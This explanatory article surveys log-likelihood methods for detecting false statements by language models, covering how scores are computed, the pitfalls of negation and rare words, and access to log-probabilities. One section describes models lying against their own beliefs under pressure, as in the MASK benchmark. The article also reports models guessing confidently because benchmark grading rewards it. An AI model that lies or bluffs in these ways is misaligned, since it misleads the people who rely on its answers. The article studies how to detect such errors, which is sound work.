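# Log-likelihood baselines for detecting false statements by language models

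## False statements, token probabilities and how a detector is scored

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models. They write by using these probabilities to pick the next piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Some of what they write is false, and the false parts usually read as smoothly as the true ones.

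A language model computes a probability for each token as it writes an answer. The detector of false statements that needs the least computation uses only these probabilities, and treats an answer as suspect if its probability was low. Researchers call this method a log-likelihood baseline, and the single number it gives each answer is the likelihood score. A baseline is a simple method that a more elaborate one has to beat to be worth using.

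### How text gets a probability

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may read as D, EEP, SEE and K. For each token, every layer of the model computes a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. As Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can LLMs Lie?*, each layer takes the hidden state from the layer below and adds the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a small network called an MLP. In "The capital of Connecticut is", the model uses the last layer's hidden state at "is" to compute the probability that "Hartford" comes next.

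To get there, the model multiplies that last hidden state by a matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns logits z into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a whole sentence as the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on.

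P(w_1 … w_n) = P(w_1) × P(w_2 | w_1) × … × P(w_n | w_1 … w_{n−1})

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, calculate the probability of a sentence using a very small model, built from 9,332 queries to an old system that answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley. Their model predicts each word from only the word before it, while a large language model uses all the preceding text, including the prompt, but the arithmetic is the same. For "I want English food", with the end of the sentence counted as a token, the probability is 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.000031.

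Over a long text, a product like this becomes too small for a computer to store, so people work with log-probabilities, which are added instead of multiplied. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely. The natural logarithms of the five factors are −1.39, −1.11, −6.81, −0.69 and −0.39, which sum to −10.39.

Nearly two thirds of that total comes from a single step, "English" after "want". That step has a low probability because people in Berkeley rarely asked for English food, which has no bearing on whether the sentence is true. A log-probability measures how expected the words are, so using it to detect false statements relies on expected statements being true often enough for the method to be useful. How well this works depends a lot on the kind of falsehood.

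### Four things people call hallucination

A model's false output is usually called a "hallucination", but the term is used inconsistently. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 31 distinct frameworks for the term and uses it for every kind of error a model makes. For a detector that uses probabilities, it helps to separate at least four cases.

Some false statements are guesses. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. A model that spread its probability evenly over 365 dates would give each one about 0.3 percent, a log-probability of −5.9, and a likelihood score would flag whichever date it produced. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large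 language models using semantic entropy*, call such answers confabulations because they are both wrong and arbitrary, in that another run with the same prompt may give a different one. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists in large part because of how benchmarks are graded. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model tuned to score well should always guess.

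A confident error is a false statement to which the model assigns high probability. Farquhar and colleagues treat as a separate case the model that is consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception. Such a model gives the same wrong answer, with high probability, each time it is asked. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) treat knowledge and certainty as two separate axes, and allow for errors whether or not the model knows the answer and whether or not it is certain. A model can therefore lack the answer and still produce a wrong one with high probability. It can also answer correctly and consistently when asked directly, then give a wrong answer with high probability when a different prompt asks the same thing.

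"Hallucination" can also mean a claim that a supplied document doesn't support. This is the older meaning, used in translation and summarisation, where the standard definition is content "unfaithful to the provided source". *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) gives an example in which the German source is a complaint that bus and underground tickets are too expensive, above all in Stockholm. The system translated it as "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." Such a hotel may exist, but the translation is a hallucination because the source doesn't mention one. Under the same definition, a faithful translation of a false document would not count as a hallucination.

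The last case is the lie, which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define in *The MASK Benchmark* as a statement that differs from the model's own belief, made with the intent that the receiver take it as true. They define belief by a procedure. They first give the model a prompt with a reason to say something false about a fact. Then they ask about the same fact three times without that pressure, adding two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no, and record no belief if these neutral replies disagree. Comparing the pressured statement with the belief measures honesty, while comparing the belief with the facts measures accuracy, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

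By that definition, a model with a mistaken belief could lie and happen to say something true. The narrower definition is more useful for detecting false statements. It counts a statement as a lie only if the statement is false and the model shows elsewhere that it has the correct answer.

In the chain rule, each token's probability is conditional on the text before it, so a likelihood score might not detect lies well. For example, Huan and colleagues use the prompt "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" Since "Sydney" is a sensible continuation of that prompt, there is no reason to expect the model to give it low probability.

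### The model's own answer and someone else's sentence

A likelihood score can be attached to two quite different objects, and results for one often don't carry over to the other.

In the first setting, the model answers a question and the detector scores that answer. Orgad and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which researchers let the model answer freely, compare the reply with a reference answer, and label it right or wrong. The resulting dataset is specific to that model, because another model would make different mistakes. The wording is the model's own, and generating it already produces the token probabilities, so no separate computation is needed.

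In the second setting, someone other than the model wrote the sentence. The researcher runs it through the model and records the probability the model gave to the token that came next at each position. The researcher can use the same sentences for every model, but the score also reflects the writer's choice of words.

Kalai and colleagues built a proof on the second setting. Mix valid statements half and half with errors picked at random, and call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors (364 for a birthday). They then prove that

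err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the model's error rate when it generates text, err_iiv is the share of the mixture that the threshold misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold, and they argue that ordinary pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, keeps it small. For birthdays that never appeared in the training data, the threshold does little better than chance, so err_iiv is close to one half and the model will get nearly all of those birthdays wrong.

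A model's probabilities can't identify which of two dates for the same obscure person is true. Likelihood scores can still help detect the model's own errors, which is an easier task because the detector only has to rank answers to different questions by the probability the model gave each one. If the model gave 0.3 percent to its date for an obscure person and nearly 100 percent to its date for Einstein, the less certain answer is easy to spot.

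### Calibration, ranking and probes

People want two things from a confidence number, ranking and calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70 percent of the answers it gives 70 percent confidence are correct. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast of rain.

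The standard measure of how well a detector ranks answers is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of false answers caught against the share of correct answers wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that the detector ranks a random false answer as more suspect than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

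Suppose a model gives two false answers, with log-probabilities of −3.0 and −0.4, and three correct ones, at −0.2, −0.5 and −1.0. There are six pairs of one false and one correct answer. The false answer at −3.0 scores lower than all three correct ones, while the one at −0.4 scores lower than only one of them. The score orders four of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.67.

A model can score perfectly on either calibration or AUROC and badly on the other. A model that gives 70 percent to every answer and gets 70 percent of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same probability. Squaring every probability in a calibrated model ruins its calibration but doesn't change its AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order.

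AUROC also does not depend on how rare errors are, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. If 17 of 1,000 answers are false and a threshold flags 5 percent of the correct ones, the detector raises about 49 false alarms and catches at most 17 false answers.

The main alternative to using output probabilities is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a label, here true or false. A probe is usually linear, which means it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. For example, if a toy hidden state is (0.2, −1.5, 0.7) and the trained weights are (1, −2, 0.5), the sum is 0.2 + 3.0 + 0.35 = 3.55. The logistic function converts this to a probability of 0.97 that the statement is true. A probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, whereas the likelihood score needs only the output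 probabilities.

### Where the baseline came from

Using a model's probabilities to detect its errors predates chat assistants. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) studied classifiers that sort images or texts into a fixed set of categories. They used the largest softmax probability as the detector's score and tested whether it could separate correct classifications from incorrect ones, and familiar inputs from inputs unlike the training data.

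The probability was a poor measure of confidence. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91 percent when the image was random noise, and 86 percent on real digits that it got wrong. But the probability was very good for ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.97. The AUROC was lower on harder tasks: 0.87 for photographs in 100 categories, and 0.82 for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They asked anyone proposing a new detector to compare it with this one on the same classifier. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described this detector as a general-purpose baseline "nontrivial to surpass".

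A translation system produces a string of tokens rather than one category, so the score has to combine many probabilities. Guerreiro and colleagues used the average log-probability per token. They ran a German–English system on about 1.3 million held-out sentences and had professional translators label 3,415 translations that at least one detection method had marked as suspicious. The translators found 294 hallucinations. The average log-probability caught more of them than any other method that works without a human reference translation, including COMET-QE, then a leading model for estimating translation quality, and a detector that earlier researchers had trained specially to find hallucinated words. It performed about as well as a method that uses the reference.

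I would give this result limited weight, because the translators who annotated the data saw only translations that at least one method had flagged. We can therefore use the study to compare the detectors, but not to estimate how many hallucinations they all missed. The translators also counted a translation as a hallucination only if it was detached from its source, the third kind of falsehood above, and not if it just had a wrong name or date.

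The practical reason to keep such a crude method is that it shows how much a more elaborate one adds. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained an extra module on a speech classifier's internal representations to recognise distorted recordings, and average AUROC rose from 0.80 with their baseline to 0.97. That gain is an argument for looking inside the network, and it could be measured only because both detectors ran on the same task.

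Probes don't always beat likelihood-based baselines. Farquhar and colleagues tested several detectors on 30 combinations of question sets and language models. Their own method, semantic entropy, samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. Its average AUROC was 0.790. A probe on the model's final hidden state averaged 0.687, and plain entropy, computed from the length-normalised probabilities of the sampled answers without grouping them, averaged 0.691. The probe's score alone would look like modest evidence that the hidden state carries a usable signal of correctness, but plain entropy did about as well without labelled examples. Plain entropy is closely related to the likelihood score, though it needs several samples rather than one answer.

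## Computing a likelihood score for a model's own answer

An answer's likelihood score depends on which tokens a researcher counts and how they combine the log-probabilities. Two researchers who make different choices can rank the same two answers in opposite orders, even if they start from the same token log-probabilities.

The first step is to save a number for each token as the model writes. If x is the prompt and y_1 … y_T are the tokens of the answer, the log-probability of token t is

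ℓ_t = ln p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

The score excludes the prompt's tokens. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out because some prompts are more likely than others, and including them would make answers harder to compare.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The seven tokens have these made-up probabilities: 0.5 for "The", 0.9, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 for "capital of Australia is", 0.30 for "Sydney" and 0.95 for the full stop. In another run, the model writes only "Sydney", again with probability 0.30, followed by an end token, which marks the answer as finished, with probability 0.9. Both replies make the same false claim, so a good detector should rate them about equally likely to be false.

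### Combining the tokens

The simplest score is the sum.

S = ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_T

By the chain rule, the sum of the token log-probabilities is the log-probability of the exact string. It is −2.11 for the sentence and −1.31 for the bare answer, or probabilities of 0.12 and 0.27. Using it as a detector assumes that an improbable token is evidence of error wherever it occurs. A log-probability is never above 0, so extra tokens can never raise the sum. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, point out that short answers therefore automatically look more certain. They also note that the sum is the answer's length multiplied by a per-token average, so a detector built on it partly detects long answers, and a fair test has to include length alone as a baseline.

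The effect is large even in a seven-token sentence. The six tokens other than "Sydney" have an average log-probability of −0.15, so eight tokens like them would lower the sum as much as "Sydney" does. If the model had written the correct sentence, with "Canberra" at a probability of 0.65 and the other tokens unchanged, the sum would be −1.34, and the detector would rank the sentence as slightly more suspect than the false one-word answer.

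Dividing by the number of tokens gives the mean.

M = S / T

The mean is −0.30 for the sentence and −0.65 for the bare answer, so the bare answer now looks worse. The mean makes answers of different lengths comparable only if every token is equally informative about whether the answer is right. In the sentence, five predictable words and a full stop raise the mean. A correct one-word answer with probability 0.6 on the name and 0.9 on the end token would have a mean of −0.31, so it would look slightly more suspect than the long false sentence.

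Ielanskyi and colleagues call this correction ad hoc. The length-normalised values don't add up to one over all possible answers, so they aren't probabilities. The sentence's mean log-probability converts to 0.74, which is neither the chance that the model writes the sentence (0.12) nor the chance that the sentence is true.

Perplexity is the same score on another scale.

PPL = exp(−M)

Perplexity comes to 1.35 for the sentence and 1.92 for the bare answer. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity always rises as the mean log-likelihood falls, so once the sign of one is flipped, the two rank answers identically and have the same AUROC. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, uses perplexity as its likelihood score for a single answer.

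A researcher can also keep only the least probable token.

Min = the smallest of ℓ_1 … ℓ_T

The minimum token log-probability is −1.20 for both replies, because "Sydney" is the least probable token in each. Using the minimum assumes that the error is where the model was least certain. If "The" had received a probability of 0.2, the minimum for the sentence would have been −1.61, and it would have measured the model's uncertainty about how to begin. Length also affects the minimum, since a longer answer has more chances to include an improbable word. If each filler token had a 2 percent chance of being less probable than "Sydney", the chance of at least one such token would be about 11 percent with six fillers and 55 percent with 40.

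| Score | "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | "Sydney" and end token | More suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −2.11 | −1.31 | the sentence |
| Mean | −0.30 | −0.65 | the bare answer |
| Perplexity | 1.35 | 1.92 | the bare answer |
| Minimum | −1.20 | −1.20 | neither |

Averaging the raw probabilities instead of their logarithms gives a score that is less sensitive to a single unlikely token. If the probability of "Sydney" fell from 0.30 to 0.003, the plain average for the sentence would drop only from 0.80 to 0.76, while the geometric average, which is the exponential of the mean log-probability, would drop from 0.74 to 0.38.

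Token entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model could have written but didn't. At each step it is

H_t = −Σ_v p(v | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) ln p(v | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. One can then take the mean, (H_1 + … + H_T) / T, or the maximum, the largest of H_1 … H_T. The mean assumes that every position matters equally, and the maximum that the most uncertain position decides.

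Using entropy as a score assumes that the spread of options matters more than which option the model picked. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives 0.30 to "Sydney" and 0.10 to each of seven other cities. The entropy is 1.97. If it instead gives 0.30 to "Sydney", 0.65 to "Canberra" and 0.05 to "Melbourne", the entropy is only 0.79, although the log-probability of "Sydney" is −1.20 in both cases. The difference between the two scores matters most when the model favors the right answer but random sampling picks a wrong one. If the model gives 0.97 to "Canberra" and 0.03 to "Sydney" and "Sydney" is sampled, the log-probability of −3.51 is low enough to flag the error, but the entropy of 0.13 is too low to flag it.

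Entropy also rises when a model's options differ only in wording. A model that is equally likely to open with "The" or "It" has an entropy of 0.69 at that step, even if both openings lead to the same claim. To concentrate the signal, Moore and colleagues compute entropy over only the k most probable tokens, with k from 5 to 100, or over the smallest set of tokens that holds a given share of the probability, from 50 to 95 percent. They rescale the probabilities in each subset to sum to one. Using a subset removes unlikely tokens but still treats "The" and "It" as separate options.

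The last step is to make the signs consistent. Sums, means and minima of log-probabilities go down as an answer becomes more suspect, while perplexity and entropy go up. Li and colleagues have every detector output a number that rises with the risk of a false answer, so the same AUROC calculation works for all of them. Forgetting to flip a sign turns an AUROC of 0.67 into 0.33.

Moore and colleagues convert perplexity into a measure of uncertainty by taking 1 − PPL, as one would with a probability. But under the formula they print, perplexity is already higher for less likely text, so the subtraction turns it into a measure of confidence. If their code follows the printed formula, this measure ranks answers in the reverse of the intended order.

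### Finding the answer tokens

The differences in score come entirely from tokens unrelated to which city is the capital of Australia. If only "Sydney" is counted, both replies score −1.20 by sum, mean or minimum.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, define the exact answer tokens as those that convey the information needed to answer the question. In their example, a reply to a question about the capital of South Carolina, only "Columbia" answers the question. The rest of the reply says that the city is a centre of government, culture and education, and that the State House and the state's university are there.

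That reply has 23 words. If each word were one token and punctuation didn't count, "Columbia" would have a weight of 1/23 in the mean. Lowering that word's probability from 0.95 to 0.30 lowers its log-probability by 1.15. The mean would fall by 0.58 in a two-token answer, 0.16 in a seven-token one and 0.05 in this one. Ordinary variation in how the model phrases the rest could easily hide a change that small.

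Answer tokens are easiest to find when the model is made to put them somewhere predictable. Moore and colleagues showed each model two worked examples and told it to answer immediately, without explanation, and to finish with a closing brace. They also wrote the opening formatting of the reply themselves so that the model's first token would belong to the answer. From each output, they computed scores for the whole response, the part before the brace, and the first token alone. They acknowledge that steering the format this much may limit how far the results apply to more complex tasks.

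Scoring an answer by its first token alone works only if the candidate answers start with different tokens. "Sydney" and "Canberra" would, but "New York" and "New Jersey" could both start with "New". For multiple-choice questions, the answer is a letter, and Moore and colleagues add up the probabilities of its variants, such as "A", "a" and "A.", before comparing the options.

When a model replies in free text, the researcher must first find the answer within the reply. They can ask a second language model to copy out the shortest part that answers the question, then match that text to its token positions. Mistakes at this step cause errors in the score, so it makes sense to check a sample by hand.

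A name often takes several tokens, and the model tends to be most uncertain about the first. Suppose a name has four tokens with probabilities 0.30, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99. The mean of their log-probabilities is −0.32, because the three easy tokens dilute the hard one. The sum is −1.28, which is the log-probability of the whole name. The sum is the more natural choice for short answers such as names and dates, since the filler that would distort it has already been removed.

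A softer approach keeps every token but gives it a weight. In TokenSAR, a method by Duan and colleagues that Ielanskyi and colleagues include in their comparison, a small language model measures how much the meaning of the question and answer changes when one token is missing. The score is

TokenSAR = −(R_1 ℓ_1 + … + R_T ℓ_T) / (R_1 + … + R_T)

where R_t is the change in meaning caused by removing token t. With made-up weights of 0.70 for "Sydney" and 0.05 for each of the other six tokens, the score for the sentence is 0.89. That is close to the 1.20 for "Sydney" alone, and far from the 0.30 that equal weights would give. This avoids a hard decision about which tokens count, but the result now depends on how good the second model is at judging meaning.

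Restricting the score to answer tokens also limits which errors it can detect. If the South Carolina reply had named the right city but the wrong university, the score on "Columbia" would not reflect the error. For a reply with many claims, a detector needs a separate set of answer tokens for each claim.

### Temperature, end tokens and whose probabilities to use

Most systems let the user set a temperature τ, which divides the logits before the softmax:

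p_τ(k) = exp(z_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability of 0.67 at temperature 1, 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and 0.51 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the model always picks the top token. If software recorded probabilities after temperature scaling, every token chosen at temperature 0 would have a probability of 1, and the detector could not use the scores to tell answers apart. The log-probabilities should therefore come from the unscaled distribution, regardless of the temperature used to generate the text.

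Top-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens before drawing one, causes a similar problem. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* has an example in which tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p setting of 0.5 excludes C. If the sampler then rescales the probabilities of A and B to sum to one, A's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6 even though the model's original prediction hasn't changed.

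The researcher also has to decide which text to score. One option is the greedy answer, produced by taking the most probable token at every step. Aichberger and colleagues proposed the negative sum of this answer's token log-probabilities as a detector and called it G-NLL. They justified in theory the use of the most likely answer's log-probability as a measure of uncertainty. Ielanskyi and colleagues, who include G-NLL in their comparison, describe it as an estimate of that log-probability that takes little compute. However, greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuations have probabilities of 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding then finds an answer with probability 0.24 and misses one with probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial answers at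 each step.

Sampling at temperature 1 draws from the model's own distribution, so the scored answer may be one the model rarely gives. Whichever method the researcher uses, the score and the correctness label have to come from the same answer. Pairing a sampled answer's score with the greedy answer's label would not test whether the score predicts the sampled answer's correctness.

The end token can dominate the score of a short answer. Without it, the mean for "Sydney" is −1.20 instead of −0.65. Adding an end token with probability 0.9 to the full sentence would lower its sum to −2.22 and raise its mean to −0.28. One reason to include the end token is that, without it, the probability of "Sydney" covers every reply that starts with that word. Treating all answers the same way matters most.

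Moore and colleagues found that models without instruction training often failed to produce an end token and kept writing new questions until the length limit. A score over the whole output would then mostly measure the extra questions. Software that generates several answers in parallel may also add padding tokens to the shorter ones, which Moore and colleagues removed before scoring.

A different model can also score the answer in a single pass, without generating any text. The score then measures how likely the second model would have been to write that answer, so it can flag the first model's errors only if the second model is unsure about the same questions or has better information. The two models may also split text into tokens differently. The DEEPSEEK example from Kalai and colleagues takes four tokens in one tokenizer and could take two in another, which would change the mean log-probability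 per token even if both models gave the whole word the same probability.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, raise a more basic difficulty. The chain rule makes the answer's probability conditional on that working. If r is the working, q the question and a the answer, then

p(a | q) = Σ_r p(r | q) × p(a | q, r)

Suppose three in ten of a model's chains of reasoning conclude that Australia's capital is Sydney, and that each of those makes "Sydney" 99 percent likely as the final answer. After any of those chains, the log-probability of "Sydney" is −0.01, which suggests near certainty, but the model gives that answer in only about 30 percent of all runs. The answer tokens' log-probability doesn't reflect this uncertainty because it arises earlier, when the model samples its reasoning.

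### Who can compute the score in 2026

Li and colleagues sort detectors by the access they require. Black-box methods need only the text, gray-box methods also need probabilities, and white-box methods need hidden states or other internals. Likelihood scoring is a gray-box method, and commercial interfaces offer less access to probabilities for their newest models than they did for older ones.

*Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide to its current models, requires developers to remove the settings that request log-probabilities unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so the log-likelihood score is unavailable for both. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, which suggests that they can still return log-probabilities with reasoning off. Terra's default effort is "medium", so a score computed with reasoning off would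 describe a different answer from the one most users get.

The restriction dates back to o1-preview, an early reasoning model, according to one reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Even a supported model may not return log-probabilities for every request. The user who opened the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* got them from GPT-5.1 with reasoning off, but got an empty list when the request also asked for output in a fixed data format. GPT-4.1, an older model, returned them even when the user asked for that format.

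*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities in July 2025 for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, but Google later withdrew them for newer models. Developers could get the log-probability of each chosen token and, according to Google Cloud's documentation, those of up to 20 top candidates. These values are enough to compute a sum, mean or minimum, as well as an entropy over the top candidates, but not over the whole vocabulary. Google's response format also has a field for the average log-probability of the whole reply, including filler tokens.

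J_Kvt reported in the forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* (2026) that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash no longer returned log-probabilities, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply called this intended behaviour for all 3.X models. It is less clear whether older models still support the feature, since a user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, wrote that it had stopped working on 2.5 as well. Forum posts are weaker evidence than official documentation, but the second thread also reproduces an error message from Google's system stating that the model does not support log-probabilities.

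Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but its documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists both log-probability options as "Ignored". Most unsupported settings produce no error, so a developer who ports a detector to Claude could receive answers with no scores and no explanation. Anthropic directs users to its native interface for the full set of features, but the examples it gives, such as citations and prompt caching, do not include log-probabilities.

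None of these limits apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The user can run the model and read the logit of every token in the vocabulary at every step. Moore and colleagues computed their scores this way for 30 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and generating the outputs took about five hours on A100 graphics processors. Ielanskyi and colleagues used models of up to 70 billion parameters, as did Li and colleagues in part of their benchmark. All three groups worked with open-weight models that are much less capable than the leading commercial systems of 2026, so there has been little public testing of how well the score detects errors in those systems.

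## Scoring a written statement: where likely text and true text differ

The likelihood score a language model gives a sentence depends partly on the writer's choice of words. Some researchers treat a high score as evidence that a sentence the model didn't write is true. If this worked, anyone with an open-weight model could check a claim without looking anything up.

### Fact-checking by perplexity

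In *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021) used perplexity from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to check claims. They began with a few examples in which false claims had higher perplexity. "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" scored 97, "Washing hands helps the spread of diseases" scored 201, and "All dogs speak English fluently" scored 328.

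Their detector places a passage of evidence before the claim and computes perplexity over the claim's tokens only. The detector calls a claim supported if its perplexity is below a threshold, which they chose using 2, 10 or 50 labelled claims. The threshold is the only thing to fit, and with so few examples the method usually beat classifiers that they had fine-tuned on the same claims. These are its accuracies with the largest GPT-2 and 50 labelled claims:

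| Claims | Always choosing the commoner label | Perplexity with evidence | Perplexity without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, scientific | 58.7% | 78.2% | 73.4% |
| COVID-19, political and social | 77.4% | 72.8% | 72.0% |
| FEVER (altered Wikipedia sentences) | 50.0% | 73.7% | 56.7% |

The last column is the most relevant to whether likely sentences tend to be true. When the model is given a passage first, perplexity partly measures how well the claim fits that passage, so a claim that repeats a false passage could score well. Without evidence, accuracy on FEVER was less than seven points above guessing. On the political and social claims, the detector was less accurate than a rule that labels every claim unsupported. It scored higher than that rule on macro-F1, which weights both labels equally and which Lee and colleagues preferred for unbalanced data.

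They also tested negation by swapping verbs such as "is" and "can" in the scientific claims for "is not" and "can not", or the reverse, and flipping each label. The enlarged dataset contained every claim alongside its opposite, so guessing would be right half the time. With the small GPT-2 and two labelled claims, accuracy fell from 66.8 to 53.0 percent. The perplexities of a claim and its negation differed by 122 on average, so negation did affect perplexity, but the difference was little help in telling which version was true.

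### How "not" reverses the score

A weak result from a small model in 2021 could mean only that the model had learned too few facts. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measured how probability relates to truth in LLaMA-2-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, using facts that the model had very likely learned.

One of their datasets uses the template "The city of [city] is in [country]". Each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true statements, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. Another dataset pairs Spanish words with correct or random English translations. They then added "not" to every statement. The table gives the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability, where 1 would be a perfect match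 and −1 a perfect reversal.

| Statements | Plain | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish words and translations | 0.95 | −0.89 |

For plain statements, likelihood looks like an excellent truth detector, partly because the false statements are so implausible. Examples include Baghdad being in China and "silla", the Spanish word for "chair", meaning "neighbor". The false claims that people need help with are usually more plausible. For negated statements, the same score is wrong more often than right.

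Marks and Tegmark explain the reversal with the example prompt "The city of Paris is not in". LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the sentence false. Paris and France are closely associated, and adding "not" doesn't remove the association.

The reversal can happen even if the model understands "not". Suppose a model completes this sentence with "France" only 10 percent of the time and otherwise picks evenly among 190 other countries. It would write a true sentence nine times out of ten. But the 190 true sentences would share that 90 percent, leaving each with only 0.47 percent, so the false sentence would be 21 times as likely as any one of them. I would therefore not expect a more capable model to fix the problem just by knowing more.

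Reversing the score whenever a sentence contains "not" wouldn't be a reliable fix either. People often write negations to correct a belief they think is common. One of the datasets that Marks and Tegmark adapted from earlier work includes "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", labelled true, and "Contrary to popular belief, the platypuses are not venomous", labelled false. Someone might well write either sentence, so a high probability is little help in deciding which is true, with or without the reversal.

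To separate probability from truth, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called "likely" from text that makes no factual claim. They had the smaller LLaMA-13B write passages of up to 100 tokens, then ended each with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. For example, a blurb for a market report on sweaters breaks off after the likely token "for", and a programmer's question breaks off after the unlikely token "together".

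They trained probes to tell the two kinds of ending apart from the model's hidden states, then used those probes to classify true and false statements. The probes did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability almost coincide, but worse than chance on datasets where the two are negatively correlated. A detector that has only learned to recognise likely text can therefore look like a truth detector if nobody tests it on negated sentences. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) confirmed that probes trained on true and false statements can fail in the same way if all the training statements are affirmative.

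### Rare words

Even without negation, a true sentence can score badly because it uses an unusual word. In Lee and colleagues' examples, "Chicago is one of the cities in the United States" had a perplexity of 44, and the true sentence about washing hands had more than twice that.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied a version of this problem in multiple-choice tests. A common way to score these tests is to treat the option with the highest probability as the model's choice. For a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, the options include "Whirlpool bath" and "Puddle". The model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. They call this surface form competition, because different wordings of the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability. In another example, GPT-3 picks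 "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picks "Canada" when "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A."

Small differences in detail also affect a statement's log-probability. When asked why a bar had closed, GPT-3 assigned a log-probability of about −16 to "it was 3 AM" and about −20 to "it was 3:30 AM". If these are natural logarithms, the first answer is about 55 times as likely, although both explain the closure equally well.

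### Repeated misconceptions

A false sentence can also be likely because many people believe it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has high likelihood under the model's training distribution. They wrote 817 questions designed to elicit such answers, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

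In the main test, models write their own answers and people judge them. There is also a multiple-choice version that scores likelihood directly. The researcher takes a set of true and false reference answers to question q and computes the probability of each one separately:

score = Σ_{true a} P(a | q) / Σ_{all a} P(a | q)

If two true answers have probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001, and two false ones have 0.006 and 0.001, the score is 0.3. A model that assigned much higher probabilities to the true answers than to the false ones would score close to 1.

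None of the models that Lin and colleagues tested in 2021 did significantly better than random guessing, and larger models did worse. In one family, the model with 6 billion parameters scored 12 percentage points below the one with 125 million. Larger models are usually better at predicting human text, including the false things people write.

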